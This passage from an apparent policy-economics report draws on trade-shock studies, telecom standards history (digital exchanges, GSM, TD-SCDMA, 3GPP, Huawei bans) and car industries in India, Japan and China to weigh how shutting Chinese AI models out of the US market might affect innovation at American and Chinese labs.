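The link between Chinese imports and patents is weak unless the analysis corrects for trends that began before the imports arrived. Computer firms were already patenting more each year, and Chinese imports also grew fastest in computers.

Most of the decline in patents came from weaker firms. For each point rise in imports, patents fell by 2.4 percent at firms with below-average capital per worker and barely changed at the others. Patents also fell more at firms that were less productive, less profitable or more indebted, although those differences were not statistically significant.

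Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change*, found the opposite in 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. When China's share of an industry's imports rose by 10 percentage points, patents at the affected firms rose by 3.2 percent, and their computer use and productivity rose too. For a cleaner test, they studied the end of European quotas on textiles and clothing after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The quotas had covered 77 percent of cotton fabric products but only 2 percent of wool ones, because of bargaining in the 1950s and 1960s. Firms that lost more protection patented more. Employment also fell, mostly at low-technology firms. The researchers estimate that Chinese imports explain about 14 percent of the rise in European patents per worker from 2000 to 2007.

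Autor and colleagues suggest that the inverted U can reconcile the two findings, because American industries have wider gaps between their best and worst firms, so more competition mostly adds to the number of discouraged laggards. They also note that Europe's trade with China was more balanced. Campbell and Mau (2019), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, doubt that the amount of competition differed enough to matter, because Chinese imports grew from under 1 percent of GDP to around 2 percent in both the United States and Europe.

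Campbell and Mau (2020), *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, also dispute the European patent result of Bloom and colleagues. The data contain few patents from the last years because many applications were still pending, so counts fell toward zero everywhere. Average patents per firm dropped by 94 percent between 2000 and 2005, both in industries that had been under quotas and in the others. Bloom and colleagues had added one to every firm's count so that they could take logarithms of zeros. This turns the two identical falls into 39 percent for the quota industries, which started with fewer patents, and 63 percent for the rest, so the quota industries seem to have done better. Campbell and Mau also found coding errors in a check that should have avoided this problem, and after correcting them they got either no significant effect or a negative one.

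Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021), in *A reply to Campbell and Mau*, answer that the critique challenges one of their nine results. The others concern productivity, computers and the growth of advanced firms at the expense of weak ones. That is a fair defense of the study as a whole, but the challenged result concerns patents, the study's most direct measure of innovation. French data also support the American finding. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opposing Firm-Level Responses to the China Shock*, found that competition from similar Chinese goods reduced French firms' sales, employment and innovation, mainly at firms with low productivity. Cheaper Chinese inputs had the reverse effect.

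Cheap imports probably reduce innovation at weak firms and have little effect on it at strong ones. Chinese open-weight models compete largely on price, so they put similar pressure on American labs. A ban on them would therefore mainly help the weaker American labs and give the strongest ones little reason to speed up or slow down.

### Google's withdrawal from China

The closest digital case is Google, which stopped running its search service in mainland China in 2010. In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues found a large and lasting fall in innovation afterward among Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge. These firms filed fewer patents, their patents drew fewer citations (a measure of quality), and they cited fewer foreign patents. The effect was stronger in industries where foreign technology dominated, in regions with local web filters,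 and at firms with few other sources of foreign information.

China blocked Google and its other services in 2014. Zheng and Wang, in *Shadow of the great firewall*, compared inventors in China with matched inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, the inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to their own fields, and their inventions were worth less.

Both studies measure what happened to Google's users. They don't measure how losing a strong rival affected Baidu and other Chinese search companies, so they are evidence about lost information but not about lost competition. The distinction matters for AI because a foreign model is both a rival product and a source of knowledge. A Chinese lab that no longer competes with ChatGPT at home may still read American papers and distill American models. In that case, it loses the rival but keeps most of the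 information. If shutting out the rival also takes away a good coding assistant, the engineers who used it would be in the position of Google's former users.

Local innovation doesn't always suffer when foreign owners leave. *Foreign Divestment* (Fang, Görg and colleagues, 2022) found that firms in China applied for more patents, including more of the higher-grade "invention" patents, after their foreign owners sold them to Chinese owners. The paper links the change partly to differences in tax incentives between foreign and Chinese owners, so this too is weak evidence about the effect of losing foreign rivals.

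### The size of the market

A barrier also takes away customers, and the evidence on how that affects innovation is clearer. In a 2023 draft paper, *Foreign competition and innovation*, the trade economist Elhanan Helpman cites a 2019 review by Shu and Steinwender that reports extensive evidence that access to larger markets raises innovation. Autor and colleagues cite work on French manufacturers in which rising export demand increased patenting more at productive establishments than at unproductive ones. Losing a foreign market should therefore reduce research most at the strongest labs.

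Added competition can also cancel out the innovation gains from a larger market. Bloom and colleagues describe a model by Eaton and Kortum in which lower trade costs bring each firm more customers and more rivals, and in the baseline version the net effect on innovation is zero.

### What this predicts for two labs

Losing Chinese rivals should change little for American labs at the frontier. The 2008 study of foreign entry also models entrants that are one step behind the frontier instead of at it. They spur firms at a middle distance from the frontier, discourage firms far behind, and have little effect on the leaders. The rivals that push OpenAI are level with it, and a barrier against China leaves them in place. American labs have so little Chinese revenue to lose that they should slow noticeably only if other countries close their markets too.

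The prediction for a Chinese lab several months behind is less clear. In the British data, "near the frontier" meant less than 3.5 percent behind American productivity and "far" meant at least 50 percent behind. Nobody knows how to convert months of AI progress into that scale. A lab that expects to match today's best model within a year looks closer to the "near" group, at least while it can get enough chips. On that view, protection slows the lab down by removing competition that pushes it to innovate.

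The two-firm model suggests a reason for innovation to speed up instead. Without the American leader, the Chinese labs would be level with one another in their own market rather than behind. In the worked example with full competition, this would more than triple each lab's research rate, from 0.12 for a laggard to 0.40 for a level firm. The labs would keep copying from abroad if knowledge still crossed the border. The outcome depends on how many Chinese labs remain and how hard they compete, since a single protected lab would have no rival to catch up with or pull ahead of.

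Atalar (2026) gives some support to the idea that position matters more than nationality. In this model, each buyer takes a given input from whichever supplier offers the best price for its quality. Domestic suppliers invest the most in innovation when their starting productivity is in the middle of the range, and less when it is lower or higher. Chatbots and coding tools are less winner-take-all than the model's inputs, since many customers use several at once.

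### Where AI may not fit

Some of the assumptions behind these predictions look doubtful for AI. In the two-firm model, the leader stops innovating once it is ahead because its rival would copy any further step, but leading AI labs keep innovating. They may expect their lead to grow or be pursuing a strategic prize that the model leaves out. In either case, removing a follower would change their behavior less than the model implies.

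Few firms compete at the frontier, so averages over hundreds of manufacturers may not apply to them. Helpman's *Foreign competition and innovation* (2024) models industries with a few large firms and finds that stronger foreign competitors can either raise or reduce a large firm's innovation. More productive and less productive firms can respond in opposite directions, and a firm's short-term profits may move differently from its incentive to innovate. Profit margins, the measure behind the British inverted U, are therefore a poor guide to how hard AI labs are competing.

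State money weakens the link between sales and research. American manufacturers cut research roughly in line with their sales when Chinese imports arrived. A lab funded by public contracts or subsidies could lose sales without cutting research, so foreign competition would discourage its research less and protection would help it less. Secure funding could also weaken its incentive to get ahead of domestic rivals.

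Bloom and colleagues found that import competition had its largest effect on patents after three years, a period that spans several generations of AI models. A barrier could change who leads in AI before its slower effects on research appear.

Patent and productivity measures also leave out safety work, so none of these studies could detect a lab that kept innovating at the same pace but tested its models for longer.

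## Telecoms: national equipment makers and national standards

Countries have long built separate versions of the same telecoms technology. In the 1970s and 1980s, national phone companies and their suppliers developed about a dozen rival telephone exchanges. Mobile phones then split into regional standards, which merged again with 4G and 5G. Since 2018 a growing number of governments have shut out Huawei and ZTE, the two largest Chinese makers of network equipment, yet Chinese and Western engineers still write mobile standards together.

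### Digital exchanges

A telephone exchange connects one line to another. Older exchanges used moving metal switches. A digital exchange turns speech into numbers and routes it by computer, so it takes less space, breaks down less often and can also carry data. In the 1970s a state monopoly ran the phone network in most countries outside North America and bought exchanges from national firms or from foreign firms with local factories. A government that wanted both digital exchanges and a national industry therefore backed its own design.

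A 1986 survey by NTIA, the telecoms agency of the US Commerce Department, described eight of these systems. Two were American, AT&T's 5ESS and GTE's GTD-5. The others were CIT-Alcatel's E10 from France, Ericsson's AXE from Sweden, Siemens's EWSD from West Germany, NEC's NEAX 61A from Japan, Northern Telecom's DMS-100 from Canada, and System 12, which the American group ITT developed largely in Europe. Britain had System X, and Italy also had its own design.

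Estimates from the 1980s of the cost of developing one digital exchange range from roughly $500 million, for AXE, to more than $1 billion, for System X. At those prices, ten systems that did nearly the same job cost about $8 billion to develop. By the mid-1980s about a dozen suppliers were competing for export orders, which most experts thought was far too many. China, which had no digital exchange of its own at first, bought eight systems from seven countries, and its engineers had to make them work together.

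Few of the makers survived as independent suppliers. After two decades of mergers, 5ESS, GTD-5, E10, System 12 and EWSD ended up with Nokia, a Finnish company that had started with a smaller exchange of its own. Northern Telecom went bankrupt in 2009. Ericsson kept AXE and still sells network equipment worldwide.

Closed markets clearly led to more separate development projects, but whether they slowed the technology depended on the buyer. Britain was late to adopt digital exchanges. Hansard (1984), the record of the British parliament, shows that only 51 of British Telecom's 6,758 exchanges were digital in March 1984. About 60 percent still used Strowger switches, a design from the 1890s. France's market was just as closed, but its state research laboratory put a digital exchange into public service in Brittany in 1970. The government then made telephones a national priority and ordered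 in bulk, and by the mid-1980s France had one of the most digital networks in the world. West Germany's post office backed an analog electronic design until 1979, then dropped it and started again.

Sweden and Canada had home markets too small to cover the cost of developing a telephone exchange, so Ericsson and Northern Telecom had to design for foreign customers from early on. Both sold in dozens of countries, and Northern Telecom won orders from phone companies in the United States, AT&T's home market. Britain's System X exchange had a guaranteed buyer at home but had won no foreign contracts by the mid-1980s.

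The earlier argument about fixed costs predicts duplicated projects, and by 1985 even the protected makers were looking for ways to share costs. Italian press reports from that July, collected by the US government's translation service JPRS (1985), describe a plan by Italtel, CIT-Alcatel, Siemens and Plessey to share know-how.

Equipment makers faced little competition at home in most of these countries, because a phone monopoly often divided its orders among national suppliers by quota. American and Chinese AI labs face several rivals at home, so Britain's slow progress is a poor guide to how fast they will move. It is more relevant to a country that closes its market to support a single national AI lab.

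### Mobile standards

A mobile standard defines how phones and base stations communicate. A phone can use a network only if it supports that network's standard. Governments tried four approaches to standards for the second generation of mobile networks, which brought digital calls in the 1990s, and the third, which added mobile internet in the 2000s.

| Standard | Who chose it, and why | Reach | Effect on exports |
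|---|---|---|---|
| GSM | European phone administrations and the European Community, to create one market | Nearly all of Europe, then most of the world | Ericsson and Nokia became world leaders |
| Four rival US standards | Each operator, because the regulator left the choice to the market | Patchy national coverage in the 1990s | Qualcomm's CDMA radio method became the basis of 3G |
| PDC | NTT, Japan's former monopoly, to have one national digital system | Nearly 80 million customers at its peak, all in Japan | Almost none |
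| TD-SCDMA | The Chinese government, to avoid royalties on foreign patents | One operator in China | Almost none |

GSM took nine years to get from its first meetings in 1982 to its first commercial network, which opened in Finland in 1991. Europe already had several incompatible analog systems, and a car phone often stopped working at the border. Once operators in 13 countries had committed to GSM in 1987, manufacturers could plan for a market of several hundred million people. By 2004 more than a billion people used GSM.

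At the end of 2001, about 45 percent of Americans had a mobile phone, compared with more than 70 percent of western Europeans. Competing standards explain only part of that gap. Americans also paid for incoming calls and already had cheap local calls at home, and American mobile owners talked on their phones far more than European owners did. Economists who compared larger groups of countries generally found that mobile phones spread faster under a single standard in the analog generation, but the evidence for the digital generation is less clear.

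Letting American operators choose their own standards slowed the spread of mobile phones but allowed a better technology to be tested. Qualcomm's CDMA, which lets many calls share the same frequencies by giving each a code, was unproven when Europe chose GSM. A single American standard would probably have been the older TDMA method. Because operators could choose, some tried CDMA, and every major 3G standard later used a version of it.

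Japan's system worked well at home, and NTT's mobile arm offered internet services on ordinary phones in 1999, years before they were common elsewhere. In *Leading without Followers*, Kushida (2011) asks why this lead never turned into exports, when Japanese makers of other goods had built on success at home to sell abroad. Kushida blames political and market dynamics that trapped the industry at home, and argues that bad technical choices or inward-looking standard setting cannot explain the failure alone. Japanese operators specified the phones and bought them in bulk, so makers such as NEC and Panasonic designed what the operators wanted and had little reason to build for anyone else. In 2001 Japan tried to end this isolation by launching 3G on a standard it had developed jointly with Europe, but it launched so early that its first phones did not work on the European networks that followed.

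China's 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, developed with support from Siemens, is the clearest case of a national standard causing delay. TechNode's *The TD-SCDMA Drama* (2011) explains that China hoped to avoid paying Qualcomm, but TD-SCDMA products still needed many Qualcomm patents. Because only China paid for the work, it ran late, and Beijing held back licenses for all 3G networks until 2009, more than seven years after Japan launched 3G. TechNode quotes an industry figure who attributed five years of delay to the standard.

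Beijing then assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and gave its two smaller rivals licenses for the international standards, which RCR Wireless News' *RIP* identifies as CDMA2000 and W-CDMA. By July 2011 only 6 percent of China Mobile's customers had moved to 3G, against 14 percent at China Unicom and 21 percent at China Telecom. Part of the difference is explained by China Mobile's much larger base of older phones. Five years after the launch, Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put the total investment at about 200 billion yuan ($32 billion), and China Mobile was by then phasing the network out in favor of 4G.

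The money may have bought some influence. TD-SCDMA alternates between sending and receiving on the same frequency, and China Mobile successfully argued for including a mode of this kind in the global 4G standard. But Marukawa (2014) concludes that the rewards for winning contests over mobile standards have shrunk. Marukawa also finds that these contests are fiercer when the expected market is large, and that their intensity depends on the cost of switching between standards.

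### Why 4G and 5G converged

The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the global standard, began in 1998 to specify one branch of 3G. A rival group specified CDMA2000. For 4G, Qualcomm worked on its own successor to CDMA2000, while Intel and others backed WiMAX. Verizon, the largest CDMA operator in the United States, chose 3GPP's 4G technology in 2007. Qualcomm dropped its design a year later, and WiMAX soon lost its remaining large customers.

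3GPP is not a legal entity, and no government votes in it. Companies send engineers to working groups, where they propose technical solutions, test one another's proposals and try to reach consensus. Three larger groups, covering the radio network, the overall system, and the core network and phones, meet every quarter to approve the results. Every few years they freeze a "release" that manufacturers can then build to. According to IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026), a release has no legal standing until regional standards bodies in Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India publish it as their own. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, separately approves the radio part.

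Patents give rivals a strong reason to stay in a shared standard. A company that gets its patented method into the standard can collect royalties on phones sold anywhere, but must offer licenses on fair terms. IEEE ComSoc's *ITU-R WP5D IMT 2030 Submission & Evaluation Guidelines* cites rankings that place Huawei first in 5G by patents owned and contributions made, and Qualcomm first by the value of its patents. Licensing brought Qualcomm 14 percent of its revenue in 2024 but about 39 percent of its pre-tax earnings. If the standard split into Chinese and Western versions, both companies would lose royalties on the other side.

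Scale and roaming both favor a shared standard. The cost of designing a phone chip is largely fixed, so a maker that can sell one chip worldwide undercuts a maker that needs several. Operators earn money when foreign visitors use their networks. Calls between people are a weaker reason to share a standard than they seem. A Japanese customer with a PDC phone could always call a European with a GSM phone, because the two networks passed the call between them. *Standardization versus Coverage in Wireless Telephone Networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2001) compares the European and American approaches and treats interconnection between networks as separate from compatibility.

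This system nearly broke in 2019, when Washington put Huawei on its export blacklist and American engineers could no longer be sure they were allowed to discuss technology with Huawei's engineers in standards meetings. The US government changed the rule in 2020 to permit these discussions. American firms had asked for the change, since staying away would have left Huawei with more influence over the standards. South China Morning Post's *5G global standards won't split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers* links optimism in 2021 about a single 5G standard to the rule change.

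### The exclusion of Huawei and ZTE

Countries that share a telecoms standard can still exclude suppliers that helped write it. Australia barred Huawei from 5G in 2018, and Britain ordered its operators in 2020 to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The European Union left the decision to its members until January 2026, when the Commission proposed a compulsory phase-out of high-risk suppliers, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026). The draft gives operators 36 months. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that member governments want the deadline to depend on the level of risk and the alternatives available.

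Operators say the change would be slow and expensive. Drei, one of Austria's three large mobile operators, told Xinhua (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines*, 2026) that replacing equipment at several thousand sites would cost several hundred million euros. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had reason to seek out such views, but the operators' own estimates for Europe are also high. *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the operators' trade body, estimates that direct replacement would cost €30 billion to €40 billion. For mobile networks alone, it estimates €16 billion to €22 billion, compared with the €9 billion to €12 billion implied by the Commission's estimate.

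The study also forecasts that prices would rise by 24 percent for mobile equipment, 19 percent for fixed networks and 10 percent for the links between them. It treats the ban as if the excluded suppliers had merged with the remaining ones. The method asks what share of a supplier's lost sales would go to its merger partner if it raised prices (the diversion ratio), and combines this with the profit margin. In the simplest textbook version, with two equal firms and a straight-line demand curve, the price rise is

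margin × diversion / (2 × (1 − diversion))

With a margin of 40 percent and a diversion ratio of one half, the formula gives 20 percent. This is a forecast from a static method, which leaves out the possibility that Samsung or a new supplier takes some of Huawei's place. Seven operator groups that would have to pay for the replacement sponsored the study. *Fact-Check*, by the Danish telecoms consultancy Strand Consult, objects that the claims contradict the trade body's usual positions on competition. Operators have long asked Brussels to let them merge, and the same formula would predict higher phone bills if they did.

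Prices are still likely to rise somewhat, because the market was already so concentrated. Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson together held 90 percent of European sales of radio network equipment, according to PYMNTS's *The Huawei Question*. The paper compares separate technology blocs to an agreement among the three companies to stay out of one another's territory. China and the West have both moved in that direction. Ericsson won about 11 percent of a large China Mobile 5G order in 2020 but only about 2 percent of the next one in 2021, after Sweden had banned Huawei. Ericsson's gross margin rose from about 35 percent of sales in 2018 to about 45 percent in 2024. Weaker competition in the West may have contributed, but so did cost cutting and patent income.

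Huawei's research spending rose from about 102 billion yuan in 2018 to about 180 billion in 2024, and Ericsson also raised its budget. In the simple contest model, dividing a market lowers spending, so something else must have raised it. Huawei's figure covers research on phones, software and the chips it could no longer buy abroad, which suggests that the input controls were a cause. An American ban on selling chips to Huawei gave it a reason to do more research, which a European ban on buying its antennas would not have done.

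### 6G in 2026

The companies in 3GPP have so far kept to a single standard for 6G. At a meeting in Singapore in June 2026, they agreed to write the specifications between March 2027 and the end of 2028, with the final software definitions due in March 2029, according to Ericsson's *6G standardization key milestones and RAN decisions*. They also settled the basic form of the radio signal and decided to reuse much of 5G's error-correcting code, but they could not agree on how operators should move from 5G to 6G. Operators want few options, because the many routes that the 5G standard allowed split manufacturers' research and complicated phone certification, according to IEEE ComSoc's *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting*. A single standard that allows many options can therefore cause some of the same waste as separate standards.

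Governments are also coordinating on 6G. On July 27, 2026, the United States and 24 other countries, not including China or India, launched a joint initiative. Its text, NTIA's *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026), says "like-minded nations" should shape the future of wireless communications. The signers promise not to duplicate the work of industry bodies, and each remains free to take its own position in them. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* (2026) concludes that the coalition can coordinate national positions but cannot override 3GPP or the ITU.

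6G standards could still split. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, considers two blocs more likely than complete fragmentation, since most countries cannot set standards alone. Tomás (2026), in *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, reports an analyst's warning that disagreements over frequencies and network design persist. But a Chinese vice minister called for a "unified global 6G standard" in November 2024, and Schindler (2024), in *6G split talk underlines risky work of standards-setting*, notes that companies in both China and the US share that aim. No rival specification has emerged yet.

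### Would AI converge in the same way?

The forces that held 3GPP together are mostly missing in AI. A customer in Germany gains little when someone in Brazil uses the same model, and using a chatbot does not require roaming. Labs keep their methods secret or, in the case of many Chinese labs, give away the weights, rather than collecting royalties on methods that rivals have to use. A government that closes its AI market therefore gives up access to foreign models, but its own models do not become less useful when foreigners use different ones.

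AI does have some common technical standards. Labs in both countries support the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect models to outside tools and data, and many developers copy the format of OpenAI's programming interface. These standards cover how models connect to other software, so each lab can still build and test its models as it likes. They also make it easier to replace one model with another, which increases competition in markets where both countries' labs are allowed to sell.

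In this respect, AI is more like the telephone exchange than the mobile phone. Exchanges from different makers only needed to pass calls to one another, so a dozen designs could coexist for years. Their number fell because each new generation cost more and because Europe opened public purchasing and broke up the phone monopolies. The cost of training frontier models could force similar mergers or exits. But a national lab can continue without foreign customers, as System X did, as long as a government covers its losses.

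## Cars: closed home markets with few makers and with many

After the Second World War, India and Japan both kept foreign cars out. India's carmakers then sold nearly the same models for decades, while Japan's became the world's most successful exporters. Much of the difference came from how many makers each country had and how hard they competed. China's electric carmakers have since competed much harder at home than Japan's carmakers did, and their record also shows how such competition can affect safety.

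### India and Japan behind similar barriers

India required a government license to build a car factory and granted very few. *Overview of the Indian Automobile Industry* (2017) describes three main manufacturers, Hindustan Motors, Premier Automobiles and Standard Motors, whose combined output did not exceed 40,000 cars a year for nearly three decades after independence. Buyers often waited years for delivery, so a maker could sell every car it built without improving the design. Hindustan's Ambassador, a version of a 1950s British Morris, barely changed for almost 30 years.

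In 1981 the Indian government set up a new carmaker, Maruti, and the next year it brought in Suzuki of Japan as a partner with a 26 percent stake. Maruti's small car went on sale in December 1983, and by the end of the decade the company had more than half the market. India was still keeping out imported cars, so the new competition came from within the protected market. Suzuki also brought modern technology, so rivalry was not the only cause of the industry's progress. *Influence of policies in capability evolution and industry structure* (Sharmelly and Ray, 2018) concludes from fieldwork that protection played an important part in teaching Indian firms how to run car production, so the licensing period was not a complete waste. Exports came later, after India liberalized and its factories joined global production networks, according to *From Import Substitution to Integration into Global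 Production Networks* (Athukorala and Veeramani, 2018).

Japan restricted both imports and foreign ownership. It began lifting trade restrictions in 1961 and opened most industries to foreign investment between 1967 and 1973 (Porter and Sakakibara, *Competition in Japan*, 2004). Behind these barriers, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) worried that the country had too many carmakers. In the early 1960s it tried to combine them into three groups, each specializing in a different kind of car. The companies refused, and new ones, including Honda, entered the market. Japan ended up with nine carmakers that competed in most types of car.

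Other Japanese industries had protection without this rivalry. Japan's civil aircraft makers have worked as partners on every project since 1953, with their shares of the work fixed in advance, and the country has less than 1 percent of world civil aircraft exports. In chemicals, the government coordinated entry and new capacity and allowed cartels, and the industry sold mostly to its protected home market. These contrasts suggest that rivalry mattered, but cars, aircraft and chemicals differ in many other ways.

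### A test of home rivalry

Sakakibara and Porter (2001), in *Competing At Home To Win Abroad*, tested the link between home rivalry and exports across 77 Japanese products. They measured rivalry by how much the leading firms' shares of the Japanese market changed each year. If three leaders went from 40, 30 and 20 percent to 37, 32 and 21 percent, the score for that year would be 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points. They added up the yearly scores from 1973 to 1990 and compared each product's total with Japan's share of world exports of that product in 1991 to 1993.

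Products whose makers competed harder at home had larger export shares, especially in research-intensive industries, where firms had more room to improve their products. Cartels and trade protection were both associated with smaller export shares. These results suggest that protection did not make Japan's carmakers strong, although it may have helped them survive their first years.

Success may have produced some of the rivalry in this test, because fast-growing industries attract new firms, and new firms unsettle market shares. Measuring exports after rivalry reduces this problem but does not remove it, because an industry that exported well in 1991 had often done so for years. *Market Share Instability, Concentration, and Trade in Japanese Industries* (2005) reanalyzes the same data and rejects Sakakibara and Porter's account of what makes market shares unstable. It finds that outside pressures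 explain home rivalry better than industry characteristics do. If foreign trade is one of those pressures, trade accounts for some of the rivalry.

### The 1981 limits on Japanese exports to America

By 1980 Japanese makers had 21 percent of the American car market, and Detroit's three large makers were losing money. Under pressure from the Reagan administration, Japan agreed in 1981 to a "voluntary" limit of 1.68 million cars a year. It raised the limit to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, and kept a limit until 1994, although Washington stopped asking for one in 1985. The limits only partly closed the American market, since Japanese imports still made up 18 percent of sales at their low point in 1984.

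A limit on the number of imported cars encourages exporters to send more expensive ones. If scarcity adds $1,000 to the price of every car, a $5,000 car costs 20 percent more and a $10,000 car only 10 percent more, so buyers shift toward the more expensive one. Feenstra (1993), in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change*, separated this shift from a plain price rise by estimating what buyers paid for weight, size, horsepower and equipment such as air conditioning.

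| Year | Average price of a Japanese car | Price index | Quality index | Extra price due to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | $5,175 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 1981 | $6,211 | 120 | 107 | $434 |
| 1982 | $6,834 | 129 | 113 | $707 |
| 1983 | $7,069 | 132 | 117 | $1,085 |
| 1984 | $7,518 | 139 | 121 | $1,096 |
| 1985 | $8,153 | 149 | 126 | $256 |

About half of the price rise reflected improvements in the cars. The estimates in the last column have a standard error of about $260 in the first four years, and the 1985 estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Buyers valued the improvements at less than they cost, and Feenstra estimates this waste at between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading in most years, or about $500 per car in 1985.

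Crandall (1987), in *The Effects of U.S. Trade Protection for Autos and Steel*, estimates a larger effect, about $2,400 per Japanese car in 1984, because the dollar's steep rise should have made Japanese cars cheaper. He also estimates that the limits added $750 to $1,000 to the price of American cars in 1984 and 1985. Crandall argues that because there were so few domestic makers, the limits made it easier for them to hold back output and raise prices together, and that a more competitive industry would probably have raised prices much less.

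Producers in both countries gained from the export limits. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, studied the policy with a detailed model of car demand. Atsumi (2017), in *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles*, reports their final estimates that American makers gained about $10 billion in profit and the United States as a whole lost about $3 billion, with standard errors of roughly $7 billion on each. Ries (1993), in *Windfall Profits and Vertical Relationships*, examined the share prices of seven Japanese makers and concluded that the limits had raised their profits.

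Detroit's carmakers had asked for time to become competitive, but there is little evidence that they used it well. Crandall found no effect of the limits on labor productivity after allowing for the business cycle and the long-run trend. Investment jumped in 1984 and 1985, too late for the study to measure its results. Ford and Chrysler closed about a fifth of their gap in reliability with Japanese cars between 1981 and 1985, while General Motors made no clear progress.

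The limits did bring Japanese factories to America. Honda had planned its Ohio plant before 1981, but Crandall estimates that other Japanese makers built theirs two to four years earlier than they otherwise would have. According to Atsumi, output at Japanese-owned and joint plants rose from 1,500 cars in 1982 to 1.9 million in 1995, when it made up 31 percent of American car production. *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*, from American Compass, an advocacy group that favors industrial policy, counts the factories among the policy's successes. Crandall also considers them the most lasting benefit, but draws the opposite lesson because they revived the industry by adding competitors. An American barrier against Chinese AI services would probably not have this effect, because Washington objects to Chinese ownership and control of the models, which building a data center in Ohio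 would not change.

### How China came to have so many electric carmakers

For decades China let foreign carmakers in only as partners. A 1994 policy capped a foreign firm's share of a car assembly venture at 50 percent. The policy was meant to help Chinese partners learn from Volkswagen, General Motors and others, but the state-owned partners earned good money from foreign brands and had little reason to develop strong brands of their own. Chinese brands still had about 38 percent of the passenger car market in 2020. Some of today's strongest makers, such as BYD and Geely, developed largely outside the joint ventures.

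Electric cars gave China a second chance, because foreign makers had no long lead in them. Beijing began subsidizing purchases in 2009, and in 2015 it started a list of approved battery suppliers. Only cars with batteries from listed suppliers qualified for the subsidy. By mid-2016 the list had 57 names and no foreign ones, although LG and Samsung had built battery plants in China. The list worked as a market barrier, though it didn't ban foreign batteries. By the time Beijing dropped it in 2019, the Chinese company CATL was the world's largest maker of electric car batteries.

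Beijing was by then opening other parts of the market. It removed the cap on foreign ownership of electric carmakers in 2018, and Tesla started production at a wholly owned Shanghai factory in late 2019. Chinese makers therefore had protection while they were learning, then competed at home with the world's leading electric carmaker. Japan's carmakers went through a similar sequence, but few foreign makers took much of their home market.

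Local governments were the main reason China had so many carmakers. Cities and provinces wanted car factories for jobs, taxes and prestige, so they offered cheap land, loans and direct investment. In 2020 the city of Hefei and other state investors put 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) into NIO, a startup that had nearly run out of cash. By around 2019 close to 500 companies had registered to make electric vehicles, though most never sold many. The consultancy AlixPartners counted 129 brands selling electric and plug-in hybrid cars in China in 2024, and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030.

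In the contest model, a market supports this many makers only if the state covers their losses. In China, dozens of local governments were doing so at the same time, and local officials were reluctant to let a hometown maker close.

### The price war and Beijing's campaign against it

Tesla cut its Chinese prices in late 2022 and again in January 2023, and Chinese makers followed. In May 2025 BYD, by then the market leader, cut prices on 22 models by as much as 34 percent. Chinese officials call this *neijuan*, or involution, meaning exhausting competition that gets nobody ahead. In June 2025, after the government had called in the carmakers, 17 of them promised to pay suppliers within 60 days, because many had been financing their discounts by paying late.

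The industry is still growing but earns little. *汽车大战：赢得未来还是失去未来* (高 and 霍, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, reports that makers sold 7.4 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles in the first half of 2026, 7 percent more than a year earlier. Exports more than doubled to 2.4 million, so sales inside China must have fallen by about 13 percent, partly because Beijing had brought back half of the purchase tax on these cars in January. Profits across the whole car industry fell by 20 percent and were 3.8 percent of revenue. The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers calculates that a car selling for 100,000 yuan ($14,000) now earns 1,500 yuan, according to *Rising raw material costs hit Chinese carmakers' profit margins, price war plans* (Ren, 2026).

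Even so, competition has made the leading firms fast. AlixPartners has estimated that Chinese makers develop a new car in about 20 months, half the time established foreign makers take. BYD spent more on research in 2024 than it made in profit. 高 and 霍 put the direct cost of making an electric car in China at least 30 percent lower than in rich countries. But they warn that constant pressure for lower prices is weakening suppliers' research. This resembles the pattern in the studies of import competition, where weaker firms cut innovation most.

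Beijing has spent more than a year trying to calm the car market. In September 2026 three regulators also urged carmakers to avoid sharp price swings abroad, according to Yu (2026), in *Beijing Tells Carmakers to Curb Price Wars, Strengthen Overseas Compliance*. In late October Shu (2026), in *China's auto supply chain shifts from price wars to value competition*, described a cooling price war and credited tighter oversight. Weak demand and expensive materials may also help explain the cooling. Retail sales in the first 11 days of October were 24 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *"Golden September, Silver Ten" Vanishes* (2026), and makers that earn 1,500 yuan a car have little room to cut prices further. Many makers are still fighting for customers. In June, Ren (2026), in *Can China's car market absorb 156 new models?*, described a record wave of launches that was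 forcing smaller makers to fight for survival.

A government that protects its market can therefore lose control of the pace of competition inside it. Chinese AI labs have also had price wars, and local governments have tried to attract them, but there should be far fewer labs than carmakers because frontier models are so expensive to train.

### Driver assistance and the crashes of 2025

As hardware prices fell, carmakers competed on software. In February 2025 BYD announced that it would put its driver-assistance system, called "God's Eye," into nearly all its models at no extra charge, including a car that cost 69,800 yuan. Rivals answered with similar offers. Many advertised "smart driving," although the driver was responsible at all times.

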